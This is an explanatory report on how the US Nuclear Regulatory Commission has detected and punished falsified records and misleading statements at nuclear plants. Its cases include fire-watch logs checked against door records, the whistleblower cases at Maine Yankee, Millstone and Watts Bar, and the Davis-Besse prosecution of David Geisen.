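Several plants discovered falsified records within months of the misconduct rule taking effect. On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at Seabrook in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security department's door records and found that the operator had marked areas as satisfactory that he had apparently never entered. Millstone in Connecticut then checked its own logs and found that several operators had not completed rounds they had signed for. Oyster Creek in New Jersey caught others through random comparisons it was already making. At Vogtle in Georgia, two technicians did not follow the procedure for testing part of the system that shuts down the reactor, then made up the data.

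The NRC described these cases in April 1992 in Information Notice 92-30, *Falsification of Plant Records*. The notice required no response, but it reminded workers that the agency could now act against them personally. By then at least one worker at Seabrook, Millstone or Oyster Creek had lost his job, several had resigned, and their employers had suspended several more.

NRC inspectors then reviewed record-keeping at plants across the country. In October 1993, the NRC told the industry in *Verification of Plant Records* that at least one log entry did not match the door data at about 30 sites. That figure is a poor measure of how common falsification was, because some plants had far more card readers than others and some checked many more entries. But it does show that the problem was not confined to a few badly run plants.

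The NRC sent a notice of violation to every company where it found falsified logs, but fined none of them and took no action against individuals. It reasoned that the companies had found the violations, fixed the weaknesses and disciplined the staff. It warned that it might punish individuals directly next time.

### Comparing a log with a door

Signed inspection logs are easy to compare with card-reader records, but the results take some care to interpret. In an invented example, a guard has to inspect a pump room every hour. The room has one door, with card readers on both sides, and a proper inspection takes about four minutes. He signs for eight inspections in one night.

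| Patrol logged | Door record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | His card: in 22:03, out 22:08 | He did the patrol |
| 23:00 | His card: in 23:01, out 23:06 | He did the patrol |
| 00:00 | A colleague's card: in 00:02, out 00:07 | He may have followed the colleague in |
| 01:00 | His card: in and out within 20 seconds | He went in but can't have inspected the room |
| 02:00 | Nobody entered | The entry is false |
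| 03:00 | Nobody entered | The entry is false |
| 04:00 | Nobody entered | The entry is false |
| 05:00 | His card: in 04:58, out 05:03 | He did the patrol |

Three of the eight entries look sound, and three are false unless the door reader failed. A technician can check the reader, which was working at 01:00 and again at 04:58. Checking the midnight entry requires interviewing the colleague. The 01:00 entry would have passed a check that covered only whether the guard had entered each hour.

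A plant can catch false patrol entries by checking only a random sample. If a guard skips one patrol in ten but logs them all, and a supervisor checks 20 random entries a month, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so the supervisor has about an 88% chance of catching him in the first month. If the guard skips only one patrol in a hundred, the chance is about 18% a month, and he is still more likely than not to be caught within four months.

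NRC investigators compared patrol sheets with key-card records at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. In October 2012, a fire damper failed to close off an air intake in the building that houses the emergency diesel generators, so the plant assigned contract workers to patrol the building every hour. Its procedure required them to enter with a key card, but the card records showed that on multiple occasions nobody had gone in. On six dates that autumn, six people had initialled sheets for patrols that did not happen, according to the NRC's *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant* (2014). All six told investigators they understood the requirements. Two foremen admitted asking subordinates to sign for missed patrols to cover up the lapses.

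### What a door record can't show

Card reader records can show that someone was present without showing whether he did the work. At the South Texas Project, guards had to inspect the whole room, including behind panels, and then scan a point on the wall. In May 2014 a supervisor wrote "scan and go" instructions telling them to look only at the areas where fire protection was impaired. Five people said they had warned him that this broke the procedure. According to the NRC's *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2017), guards recorded 20 patrols as complete in about a week without inspecting the whole room. Scanner data would not have exposed them, because they had scanned the wall. The practice stopped when the plant's quality assurance staff ordered the supervisor to remove the instructions.

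The same supervisor later closed a report about a missing fire-watch log by writing that interviews had confirmed the patrols. Four people, including those he had supposedly interviewed, told investigators that he had never asked them. The log turned up later and showed that the guards had done the patrols correctly. The NRC still treated his statement as an apparent violation of the accuracy rule, because it relies on such reports as evidence that a plant follows its procedures. That is sensible, since he had no way of knowing that his guess was right.

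In September 2019, a shift manager at River Bend stuck a bright yellow placard on an alarm panel to test whether an experienced operator and a trainee would notice it on their rounds. The operator walked past, pointed towards three panels and called out their numbers without looking at them. The trainee assumed the operator had checked them and entered the readings as satisfactory. Neither had seen the placard. A planted sign costs almost nothing and tests attention as well as presence, but only at the panel it is attached to.

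Timestamps can expose a false maintenance record, as they did at Turkey Point in Florida. On 10 July 2019 two technicians went to calibrate an oil pressure switch on a pump serving Unit 4. By mistake they began work on the matching pump in Unit 3, which was running, and it shut down at 10:09. After realising their error, they marked several steps of the Unit 4 job as complete in an electronic work order between 10:15 and 10:17, although they had never touched that pump. According to the NRC's *Turkey Point Nuclear Generating Station* (2021), they also signed a form stating that they had restored its valve and switch.

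The technicians phoned their supervisor and department head, who should have told the control room immediately. Instead, the department head held a meeting and said they would keep the matter "in house". He went to the control room, learned that operators already knew the pump had stopped, and did not mention his technicians. He then told plant management that human error had caused the shutdown. The next day, someone at the plant reported the earlier plan to keep quiet, and the company, Florida Power & Light (FPL), investigated and dismissed all four.

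This was the plant's second case in six months. In January, three mechanics had recorded false measurements for a valve in the system that supplies emergency cooling water. FPL found the false measurements while looking into a different concern the NRC had raised. The valve turned out to be in good condition.

### Why some companies paid and others didn't

| Plant | What the NRC found | Result for the company |
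|---|---|---|
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | Seven contract workers skipped fire watches and falsified logs, 2013–14 | Confirmatory order, no fine |
| Vogtle, Georgia | At least 13 operators logged rounds they had not completed, 2016 | $145,000 fine proposed |
| Grand Gulf, Mississippi | Three operators skipped areas and made false log entries, 2016 | Confirmatory order, no fine |
| Robinson, South Carolina | Operators skipped hourly fire checks of two diesel generator rooms and falsified logs, 2017 | Confirmatory order, no fine |
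| Turkey Point, Florida | Seven employees engaged in deliberate misconduct in two incidents, 2019 | $150,000 fine |

The number of people involved doesn't fully explain these results. The NRC found the Vogtle violations in one of its own inspections, which probably affected the result there. The Waterford and Robinson settlements came from mediation. Duke Energy agreed to retrain staff at Robinson and at its five other nuclear plants, according to the Associated Press' *Officials* (2020).

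The NRC departed from its usual method of calculating fines at Turkey Point. It gave FPL credit for both finding and correcting the violations, which would normally have reduced the fine to zero, but used its discretion to impose the base amount because so many people had lied in such a short time and two of the seven were bosses who had tried to hide the error. According to the Miami Herald, FPL said that it would pay the fine and that the people involved no longer worked there.

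Critics thought the NRC was too lenient with Entergy, which runs Waterford. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, complained that the agency had waived action that could have led to large fines. Entergy replied, in the Herald-Guide's *Entergy not penalized for falsified inspections*, that it had found and reported the initial problem. Rewarding that makes sense, because the company holds the door records and can check them far more often than the NRC can.

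But Entergy's later record gives the critics some support. The Waterford order of April 2016 covered all of the company's reactors. That same year, three of its operators at Grand Gulf were skipping parts of their rounds. In April 2019 the NRC cited both Waterford and River Bend because operators had failed on numerous occasions to tour all the required areas, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. The placard incident at River Bend followed that September. None of these cases brought a fine for skipped rounds or false logs. (River Bend did pay a price in 2021, when the NRC proposed a $150,000 fine, but that was because an employee had lent out a restricted key.)

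This could mean that settlements and notices don't deter much, or that Entergy was finding more because it had started looking harder, as the placard suggests. The Waterford order focused on fire watches and contract workers, so it may have done little about operators' rounds.

### Were workload and supervisors to blame?

Workload explains some cases. In the 1993 review, one plant found that its operators could not reasonably finish their rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep changing in and out of protective clothing. At other plants, operators were careful on the first tour of a shift and much less careful on the second. Some operators thought a signature meant only that somebody had done the round. At South Texas, a guard who admitted to a lapse in attention had worked 17 hours without relief, despite asking for it several times. The NRC concluded his lapse was not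 willful, so investigators take working conditions into account.

At Sequoyah, the workers understood the rules and foremen asked for false signatures, so tiredness and confusion don't explain what happened. At Vogtle, 13 operators falsified records of their rounds within three months, which individual dishonesty alone doesn't explain. Skipping rounds had probably become normal there, and supervisors should have noticed.

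Sanctions sometimes went beyond the most junior staff. FPL dismissed a department head along with his technicians. At Waterford, the NRC found that a supervisor had deliberately failed to act on information about the fire watches, and that a manager had given false information about whether one of the guards was trustworthy. But the highest-ranking people at fault in these cases were middle managers who had taken part in the deception or ignored a warning.

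A manager who only sets an impossible schedule is much harder to hold responsible under a rule that requires knowledge, because he can say he expected staff to tell him if they ran out of time. The 1993 letter offered a more practical remedy, which was for companies to verify that workers had enough time to complete their rounds.

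## What did the rules achieve when insiders revealed a concealed problem?

Door records can expose a skipped patrol, but they are little help when engineers misdescribe a calculation or managers leave out who made a decision. In those cases, the NRC depends heavily on people with inside knowledge. Insiders came forward at Maine Yankee, Millstone and Watts Bar, and the NRC secured changes at all three plants, mostly by using powers other than the accuracy and misconduct rules. Those two rules produced few penalties and seldom affected senior managers.

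### Maine Yankee

In late 1995 Robert Pollard, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, received an anonymous three-page letter and 128 pages of documents. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal Probe of Maine Nuclear Plant*, the writer claimed to have worked for several years at Yankee Atomic, which did safety analysis for the Maine Yankee plant. The writer alleged that Maine Yankee's operators had knowingly used faulty data in a computer simulation to show that the plant could safely run at higher power.

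The simulation modeled pipe breaks, in which the reactor loses cooling water and emergency pumps have to replace it before the fuel overheats. The largest break is not necessarily the worst, so the NRC requires companies to calculate the effects of a range of break sizes.

The NRC had authorised Yankee Atomic's program for breaks of up to 0.7 square feet, but at Maine Yankee it stopped working at 0.35. The company concluded that the worst small break was 0.15 square feet, because fuel temperatures fell for larger breaks. But the plant's previous program, used for about 20 years, had calculated that the worst small break was about 0.5 square feet, a size the new one couldn't analyse. According to the NRC's final decision on the case, *EA-96-299* (1998), Maine Yankee therefore ran for a full operating cycle without having shown that its emergency cooling could handle the worst accident.

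The NRC received the allegations on 4 December 1995 and had a team at Yankee Atomic's offices a week later. On 3 January 1996 it limited Maine Yankee, which was closed for repairs, to 2,440 megawatts of heat instead of 2,700. The NRC had set 12 conditions when it approved the program in 1989, and Maine Yankee had not met several of them. The order, printed in the Federal Register (1996), therefore did not depend on whether anyone had lied, and the agency left the allegations of wrongdoing for later.

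Those took almost three more years. The NRC's investigators concluded that Maine Yankee and Yankee Atomic had acted willfully. The enforcement staff disagreed about Maine Yankee, finding that its people had acted in good faith but used poor judgement. The staff pointed out that a technical report cited in the company's own submission disclosed where the program had stopped. In the staff's view, the analysis had a serious gap, but the company had not tried to hide it.

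The NRC did find two smaller breaches of the accuracy rule. In 1992 Maine Yankee had reported using an approved program to set the reactor's operating limits, but it had used another one for small breaks. In 1996 two engineers signed that they had checked some electrical contacts with a meter, but they had checked them by eye because the meter couldn't give a valid reading in that circuit. The investigators thought the engineers had acted deliberately, but the staff again accepted that they had acted in good faith. Both violations were level IV, the lowest. The NRC maintained that one other submission, a 1986 document about the capacity of a steam valve, was willfully inaccurate, but chose not to cite it, partly because it was so old.

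Maine Yankee paid no fine, even though the NRC rated the emergency cooling violations level II. The plant had closed permanently in August 1997, the company had replaced nearly all its managers, and it ran no other reactors. Further analysis had also shown that the gap had no actual safety consequence. A wider NRC assessment in 1996 had found more tangible dangers, including a wire that had apparently been missing since 1991. Without it, an emergency pump would not have started automatically.

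### Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and a campaign group petitioned the NRC about Unit 1. They alleged that the company was knowingly moving more fuel into the storage pool during refuelling than its licence allowed, and that it had obtained licence changes through material false statements (Federal Register, 1999).

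The NRC answered in May 1999, nearly four years later, with a level III notice of violation based partly on the company's willful submission of inaccurate or incomplete information. This confirmed the petitioners' claim about false information, but the NRC proposed no further fine. It reasoned that the company had already addressed the basic cause after a $2.1 million fine in December 1997, which was for numerous violations at all three reactors and was the largest the NRC (1997) had ever proposed. The NRC considered that it had in effect granted the petition.

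Separately, the company admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operator licences, according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*. The NRC recorded that in September 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 19 violations of the Atomic Energy Act and 6 of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $10 million in fines and other compensation. Grist credited complaints from plant workers and consumer groups with prompting the three-year federal investigation, but it is less clear whether a worker exposed the training records in particular.

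The long shutdown of the reactors probably cost the company more than the criminal case did. A large reactor that earns about $960,000 a day loses $10 million in sales in less than 11 days. The NRC gave several reasons for ordering the reactors to stay closed, including that staff no longer felt able to raise safety concerns. It allowed two units to restart before the criminal case ended because it was satisfied that the company had fixed its operator training.

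Some of the workers who spoke up suffered for it. In March 1999 the NRC (1999) proposed an $88,000 fine against the company for discriminating against two employees. A month later the NRC (1999) acted against the company and a former vice president for discriminating against three employees who had raised safety concerns.

### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. On 11 November 2015, operators were heating up Unit 1 after a maintenance shutdown. Cooling water expands as it warms, so operators have to drain some to control the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. The normal drain line was out of service for a valve repair. The next scheduled step would close a second line, leaving only a backup that the control room crew doubted could drain enough water.

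The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020) sets out what investigators learned. Managers in the outage control centre, which coordinated the work, wanted to keep going. The operations director challenged the shift manager, who did not want to close the second line but eventually gave in. Waiting for the repair would have taken six hours at most. With only the backup open, the water level rose from about 45% to 79% in 80 minutes, and the crew had to reopen the second line. Nobody was hurt and nothing broke, but the control room log contained no record of the loss of control or of how the crew had regained it.

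That afternoon the shift manager warned colleagues by email to "never let anyone talk you into" doing the same. On 18 December he told NRC investigators that nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision. After the interview he wrote in another email that senior management had really made the decision, and that he had not told the NRC this. He suggested that he feared retaliation.

Other employees were reporting the same fear. On 4 January 2016 someone complained to TVA's inspector general about a hostile working environment in the operations department, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017). The inspector general investigated and passed information to the NRC. TVA also had two consultants look into a confidential tip, but a later review found that the consultants had been told what to include and leave out, the Associated Press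 (2017) reported.

In March 2016 the NRC told TVA in a letter that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and asked for a plan to fix this within 30 days. (The letter is attached to Kabat's *TVA/Wetzel* (2019), a lawyer's email to a federal labour investigator.) Here too, the NRC could press for changes without first establishing that anyone had lied.

Deciding whether anyone had lied took much longer. In March 2020 the NRC listed 12 apparent violations, six of them under the accuracy rule. It suspected that TVA staff had given an inspector a misleading reason for opening the valves, left the outage control centre's role out of presentations to the agency, and removed criticism of the centre from an internal report. TVA replied that its staff had been forthright and had used the best information they had. According to the NRC's *Summary of Resolution of Apparent Violations*,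 the agency dropped five of the six accuracy charges. For the sixth, it cited only the shift manager's answers to investigators and found no violation by a second manager it had suspected.

The NRC proposed fines of $903,471 on 6 November 2020, three days before the five-year limit expired for the earliest violation. The following July it cut the total to $303,471 because it concluded that it lacked enough evidence that the other violations were willful. The remaining fine was the legal maximum for the shift manager's answers, which TVA did not contest, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*.

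| Case | From first report to a decision on honesty | False information the NRC or a court established | Penalty for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 2 years 10 months | Two unintentional errors, and a willful one from 1986 that the NRC did not cite | No fine |
| Millstone, fuel storage | 3 years 9 months | Willfully inaccurate submissions | Level III notice, no further fine |
| Millstone, operator training | About 3 years of federal investigation | Faked qualifications for 19 candidates | Part of a $10 million criminal settlement |
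| Watts Bar | 5 years, plus 8 months to revise the fines | The shift manager's answers | $303,471 |

### Did it help that the accuracy rule needs no proof of intent?

The rules helped a little. At Maine Yankee, the NRC could cite two inaccurate records even though it accepted that the people responsible had acted in good faith. But because there was no intent, it rated both violations at severity level IV, which doesn't normally lead to a fine.

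An unintentional error can rank higher if it misleads the agency about something important. In 2019 the NRC put a separate TVA violation at level III, with a base fine of $145,000, for inaccurate information about Watts Bar's supply of outside electricity. It reasoned that with accurate information it would have investigated much further or reached different conclusions. The case came from an NRC inspection. The rule works well for technical facts like this because inspectors can check them against the equipment.

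The dropped charges at Watts Bar suggest that the rule is weaker when a disputed statement concerns why something happened. The NRC did not have to prove that TVA's managers meant to mislead it, but it did have to show that the information they gave was materially incomplete or inaccurate. It published no detailed reasons for dropping five of the charges. One plausible explanation is that several of them concerned the causes of the event, and an account of why something happened is partly opinion. It is much easier to show that a valve did not open at the recorded time than to show that a report puts too much of the blame on the operators. TVA's defence that its staff had relied on the best information available also fits the North Anna exception for sincere and competent opinions.

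The NRC was plainly unhappy with this result. In the letter proposing the fines, *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2020), it complained that senior managers and staff had "failed to communicate with candor, clarity, and integrity" on several occasions, even though it had just closed most of the charges about those occasions without finding a violation.

### Did the misconduct rule reach the people who decided?

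The rules achieved little at Watts Bar. In 2021, the only person there whom the NRC still held to have deliberately misled it was the shift manager, who had argued against going ahead. The NRC blamed the plant's weak safety culture directly on the site vice president and the plant manager, but attributed none of the willful violations to either. In November 2020, it sent notices of violation to two managers and an operator but announced no bans (NRC, 2020).

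The case against the shift manager was reasonable. He gave investigators answers that his emails contradicted, and his training had covered his right to take concerns to the NRC. Despite his fear of retaliation, he spoke openly to TVA's internal reviewers a few weeks later. But the people who had pressed him to go ahead faced less risk under the rule than he did, because he was the one who had to explain the decision under questioning.

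At Maine Yankee, the enforcement staff's finding of good faith meant that the misconduct rule could not be applied to the plant's own employees over the emergency cooling analysis. The NRC separately demanded that Yankee Atomic and its successor explain why their work was not willfully deficient. In that demand it identified two individuals, a group manager and a lead engineer, neither of whom was an executive.

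The NRC has had more success in naming executives when the accusation is retaliation, as with the former vice president at Millstone. In 2020 it also banned a TVA vice president for five years in a retaliation case, although the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2020) set aside the ban's immediate effect. A senior manager usually has to make or approve the decision to remove an employee, so that decision is easier to trace than a misleading presentation that many people worked on.

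### Would the problems have surfaced anyway?

At Maine Yankee, the insider helped mainly by telling the NRC where to look. The company had submitted its analysis for the affected operating cycle in August 1993, but the agency didn't send a team until the insider's letter prompted it to, more than two years later. Halper (1996) reported that the NRC's inspector general then found a series of flaws in the agency's oversight of the plant. The same inquiry found that Maine Yankee's engineers had known the program was faulty and had not contacted the NRC. Without the letter, the gap could easily have gone unnoticed until the plant closed.

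The startup at Watts Bar would probably have come to light even without the complaint to TVA's inspector general. Plant computers had recorded data from that day, and by 11 December 2015, more than three weeks before the complaint, an NRC inspector was asking why the valves had opened. But the data could not show who had pressed for the startup to continue or why operators had kept quiet. In April 2016 the NRC treated the missing log entries and the breach of procedure as minor violations, then reopened both after its investigators interviewed staff and read their emails.

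Millstone is harder to judge. Inspectors could have compared the amount of fuel in the pool with the limit in the licence, so they might have found the excess without Galatis. It would have been much harder to show that the company knew its submissions were inaccurate without help from an insider.

The NRC did less to make speaking up safe. Maine Yankee's letter writer relied on anonymity, and the findings of discrimination at Millstone came only after employees had suffered it. At Watts Bar, NRC inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 136 employees about six months after the agency's warning letter. Most said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, but nearly half thought doing so could lead to retaliation.

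## How does the NRC prove what a person knew?

The NRC usually has to infer what people knew from what they had read, whom they had spoken to and what they stood to gain. It can have a lot of this evidence and still lose a case. A federal jury convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, of making false statements to the NRC. The agency's own tribunal then cleared him over essentially the same statements, even though it required less proof than the jury did.

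### A deadline for inspecting the nozzles

FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie, at the time. A domed steel lid called the reactor head covers the vessel that holds the fuel. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the head, and operators lower control rods through them to slow the nuclear reaction. They add boric acid to the cooling water for finer control. The acid doesn't harm the vessel's stainless steel lining, but if it leaks, it corrodes the carbon steel outside.

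In 2001 a similar plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles instead of along them. Water pressure could blow a nozzle with such a crack out of the head. On 3 August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which required vulnerable plants to describe their inspections over the previous four years, including anything that had blocked the view. High-risk plants such as Davis-Besse also had to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or show why they could safely wait.

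FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in April 2002. Its argument depended on inspections in 1996, 1998 and 2000, none of which had gone well. The federal appeals court that later heard Geisen's case described the inspections in an opinion attached to *NRC Staff’s Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen’s Notice* (2010). Technicians could see the head only by pushing a camera through 18 small openings around its base, and they couldn't see the very top. Boric acid from leaking joints had piled up there, and by 2000 it blocked five of the openings.

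Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of cleaning the head in 2000, put a formal hold on restarting the reactor because of the deposits. Geisen lifted the hold, writing that the head would be clean before the reactor restarted, but it was not.

### What the plant told the NRC

FirstEnergy answered the bulletin in five letters between 4 September and 1 November 2001, and in several calls and meetings. Siemaszko's first draft claimed that the plant had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had directed the 1996 inspection, questioned that figure and then a revised figure of 90%. He still signed the sheet approving the first letter, and later testified that the letter misrepresented how thorough the inspections had been.

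The NRC was not satisfied, and in late September it urged the plant to shut down by the end of the year. Geisen then took a larger role. On 3 October he told the agency in a conference call that the plant had inspected the whole head, and that deposits had hidden only five or six nozzles. On 11 October, using information he had compiled, the plant claimed in a slide shown to the NRC that videos from 1998 or 2000 showed every nozzle free of suspicious deposits. He later admitted realising right after the meeting that the videos did not cover every nozzle.

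He had asked Siemaszko for a table showing the condition of each nozzle, and now told him to add the 1996 inspection. Siemaszko had not seen the head that year and relied on what others told him. At Geisen's trial, an expert witness, Melvin Holmberg, went through the videos nozzle by nozzle. His results differed sharply from the plant's:

| Inspection | Nozzles the plant said it had viewed (of 69) | Nozzles Holmberg could see | Nozzles he could see well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
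|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure mattered most because FirstEnergy assumed that the nozzles were sound when that inspection ended, and so that no crack could have started before May 1996. It calculated that a crack would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, which gave the plant until about November 2003. If the inspection had missed a cracked nozzle, the calculation started from too late a date and the plant might have had no margin.

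One of two letters sent on 30 October contained still photographs from the videos. Siemaszko chose the photographs, and Geisen wrote captions describing them as "representative" of the head. The photographs showed none of the larger piles of boric acid. In one caption, Geisen wrote that the plant had verified that a pile was not "active or wet" and so posed no corrosion threat.

The NRC gave way in early December, after the company offered to bring the shutdown forward to 16 February 2002.

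### The hole in the reactor head

During that shutdown, one of the cracked nozzles moved, and workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside it. Leaking acid had eaten through the head's 6.5 inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick, was left to hold back water at about 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, more than twice the $2.1 million it had proposed at Millstone in 1997. In January 2006 the company also accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, which postpones prosecution as long as the company keeps to the terms. It agreed to pay $28 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). This included more than $23 million in fines and $4.3 million for community projects such as restoring wetlands. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million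 for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) called the penalty the largest fine ever levied against a nuclear plant operator.

FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The Department of Justice said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by delaying the inspection. Tying a penalty to the gain is a better way to deter misconduct than the NRC's usual formula, which starts from the type of licensee and can leave a company with a profit from the violation even after it pays.

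### The employees

A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, a contractor who had coordinated the plant's answers. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements. Geisen turned down the one prosecutors offered him, which would have required him to admit that he had knowingly and deliberately caused false statements to the NRC.

Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. The jury acquitted Cook. After three days the jurors had agreed on only part of their verdict on Geisen, and the judge told them to keep trying. They then convicted him on three of the five counts. The judge upheld the verdict but called it a "close case". According to the Department of Justice, the judge sentenced Geisen to four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine. Geisen could not work for any NRC licensee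 during his probation.

A separate jury convicted Siemaszko in August 2008. He received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, and he needed his probation officer's approval to work in the industry before February 2012. The appeals court held that there was enough evidence for all three convictions (Gibbons, 2010, *United States v. Siemaszko*). The NRC had issued its own order against him in 2005 over an inaccurate condition report and work order.

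Siemaszko had tried to stop the restart in 2000, and EHS Today described him as the whistleblower in the case, but he also supplied many of the figures that made the inspections look better than they were. Goyal objected to a misleading letter and then signed it. Their objections did not protect them once they had helped send the NRC false information, and FirstEnergy dismissed both men in September 2002.

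### Did Geisen know?

The NRC had opened its own case against Geisen on 4 January 2006, when it barred him from licensed work for five years with immediate effect. An NRC enforcement panel had proposed five years because the events were so serious and another former Davis-Besse employee had received a ban of the same length. The NRC's staff wanted to pause the case until the criminal trial was over, but the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board refused, and the Commission upheld that refusal. Geisen then accepted that some of his statements had been false, so the main question for the board was whether he had known this when he made them.

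The evidence that he knew was mostly circumstantial:

- He had lifted Siemaszko's hold in 2000, so he knew that the head had needed more cleaning.
- In June 2001 he approved a memorandum stating that deposits had impeded a detailed inspection of the nozzles the year before.
- On 11 August, while the plant was drafting its first letter, Goyal emailed him and others that they couldn't clean the head through the existing openings and that Siemaszko wanted to cut three large holes.
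- John Martin, a former NRC investigator, had notes of a 2002 interview in which Geisen said he had watched the inspection videos in August 2001.
- Geisen told investigators that another engineer had given him the information about the dry pile of boric acid. That engineer denied it.

Geisen also had a motive. Moffitt, his supervisor, testified that an early shutdown would have had severe consequences for costs, fuel planning and morale, and Geisen said the site vice-president was very upset when the NRC rejected the first letter.

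Geisen replied that he had relied in good faith on people who had seen the head. Siemaszko had prepared the table and picked the photographs. As for the sheet approving the first letter, Geisen testified that he had checked the parts about the plant's design and made sure that the right members of his staff had signed.

The parties interpreted one meeting in opposite ways. On 8 November Geisen played parts of the videos for NRC staff. Allen Hiser, who attended for the NRC, testified that Geisen had fast-forwarded through the tapes and that the parts he showed were not representative. Hiser also recalled him saying that the 2000 tape was even worse, so he wouldn't bother to show it. If Geisen meant to hide the worst tape, this was a strange way to do it, because it told the NRC that the tape existed. Geisen, who had been unable to explain the pictures, then arranged for Siemaszko to go through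 the videos with the NRC.

Geisen's lawyers argued more generally, in a brief to the NRC's board, that it is fair to treat a company as knowing what its employees know, but that the NRC had to prove what Geisen himself knew. Otherwise, they wrote, it would be punishing negligence as if it were lying. This distinction is sound. At North Anna, VEPCO had to answer for a warning that never got past its site engineer. Under the misconduct rule, the managers above him would have a defence, because the warning never reached them.

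### A divided board

The board held a five-day hearing and ruled for Geisen by two votes to one in August 2009. All three judges later described the decision in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011). The majority praised the staff's "abundance of circumstantial evidence" but did not think it showed that Geisen more likely than not knew the truth. The majority thought Martin inherently credible but gave his notes no weight because they conflicted with everything else it had learned about what Geisen was doing at the time. This removed some of the strongest evidence that Geisen had seen the deposits himself.

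Judge Roy Hawkens dissented. He would have upheld the charge because the truth was in documents that Geisen conceded he had "read, closely reviewed, discussed, or approved". Much of the disagreement seems to be about how much managers take in when they read. Hawkens inferred that Geisen had understood the documents and remembered them when he wrote to the NRC. That inference is reasonable for a memorandum Geisen had approved four months earlier, but weaker for one email among many or a form from the year before.

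The Commission affirmed the decision in August 2010. It had "no doubt" that the board could have found that Geisen knowingly misled the NRC, but said it was upholding the majority whether or not it would have reached the same conclusion.

When the board ruled, Geisen had already been under the ban for almost three years and eight months, and his probation would keep him away from NRC licensees until 2011. The order had taken effect more than four years after the statements, and even Hawkens noted that the staff had had ample time to offer him some kind of hearing first. Geisen asked the NRC to pay more than $250,000 in legal fees. The board refused, partly because a reasonable person could have thought the staff's case was correct.

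### How both results could stand

A convicted person normally can't dispute, in a later civil case, any fact that the conviction depended on. This rule, called collateral estoppel, also applies in NRC hearings. The staff asked the board to apply it to Geisen, which would have settled the question of what he knew.

The difficulty was that the trial judge had allowed the jury to convict Geisen on either of two grounds. Jurors could find that he actually knew the statements were false, or that he was deliberately ignorant, meaning he strongly suspected they were false and avoided finding out. The judge told them that carelessness, negligence or foolishness was not enough. The jury did not have to specify which ground it relied on, and it didn't.

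The misconduct rule covers only actual knowledge, as the NRC's staff conceded. Because the jury might have convicted Geisen on the basis of deliberate ignorance, its verdict did not establish that he had broken the NRC's rule. The board therefore had to weigh the evidence itself.

This explains why the two results are legally compatible, but not why the jury and the board disagreed. The jury may have relied on deliberate ignorance, or it may have believed Martin, whom the board's majority discounted. The appeals did not settle which, because neither one retried the facts. The Sixth Circuit asked only whether a rational jury could have convicted, and held that the evidence was sufficient on either theory. The Commission similarly deferred to the board. Both bodies could therefore uphold opposite conclusions about the same man, little more than six weeks apart.

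The appeals court's reasoning on deliberate ignorance is also open to criticism. The court relied partly on Geisen having put little effort into confirming what he told the NRC, but a manager who was merely negligent would do the same. Deliberate ignorance requires that he suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

### The 2014 proposal

The NRC called this outcome an anomaly and in February 2014 proposed to add deliberate ignorance to the misconduct rule. The NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) took its definition from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case that the Supreme Court had decided in 2011. The test has two parts:

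1. The person believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it.

The first part of the test excludes people who should have been suspicious but weren't, and the second excludes people who were suspicious but merely failed to check. The NRC would have applied the test to both halves of its rule, so that the rule covered someone who avoided learning that information was false or that an act would cause a violation.

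Five of the six commenters opposed the idea. The sixth, Lieberman, supported it, and he also petitioned the NRC to hold vendors to the accuracy rule. The opponents, among them NEI and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argued that NRC staff would struggle to tell deliberate ignorance from recklessness or negligence. They also complained that the agency was rewriting its rule because of one case in nearly 25 years. NEI added that the change would discourage people from working in the industry.

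The Commission dropped the proposal in October 2015. In the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), it gave three main reasons:

- Staff would have to prove what a person privately believed and why they had avoided the facts. This would make enforcement slower and more complex.
- Staff already sorted willful violations into those involving actual knowledge and all others, including careless disregard. Deliberate ignorance differed from careless disregard only in degree.
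- Evidence that someone had avoided the truth would usually also be evidence that they knew it. Cases that depended on the difference would be rare.

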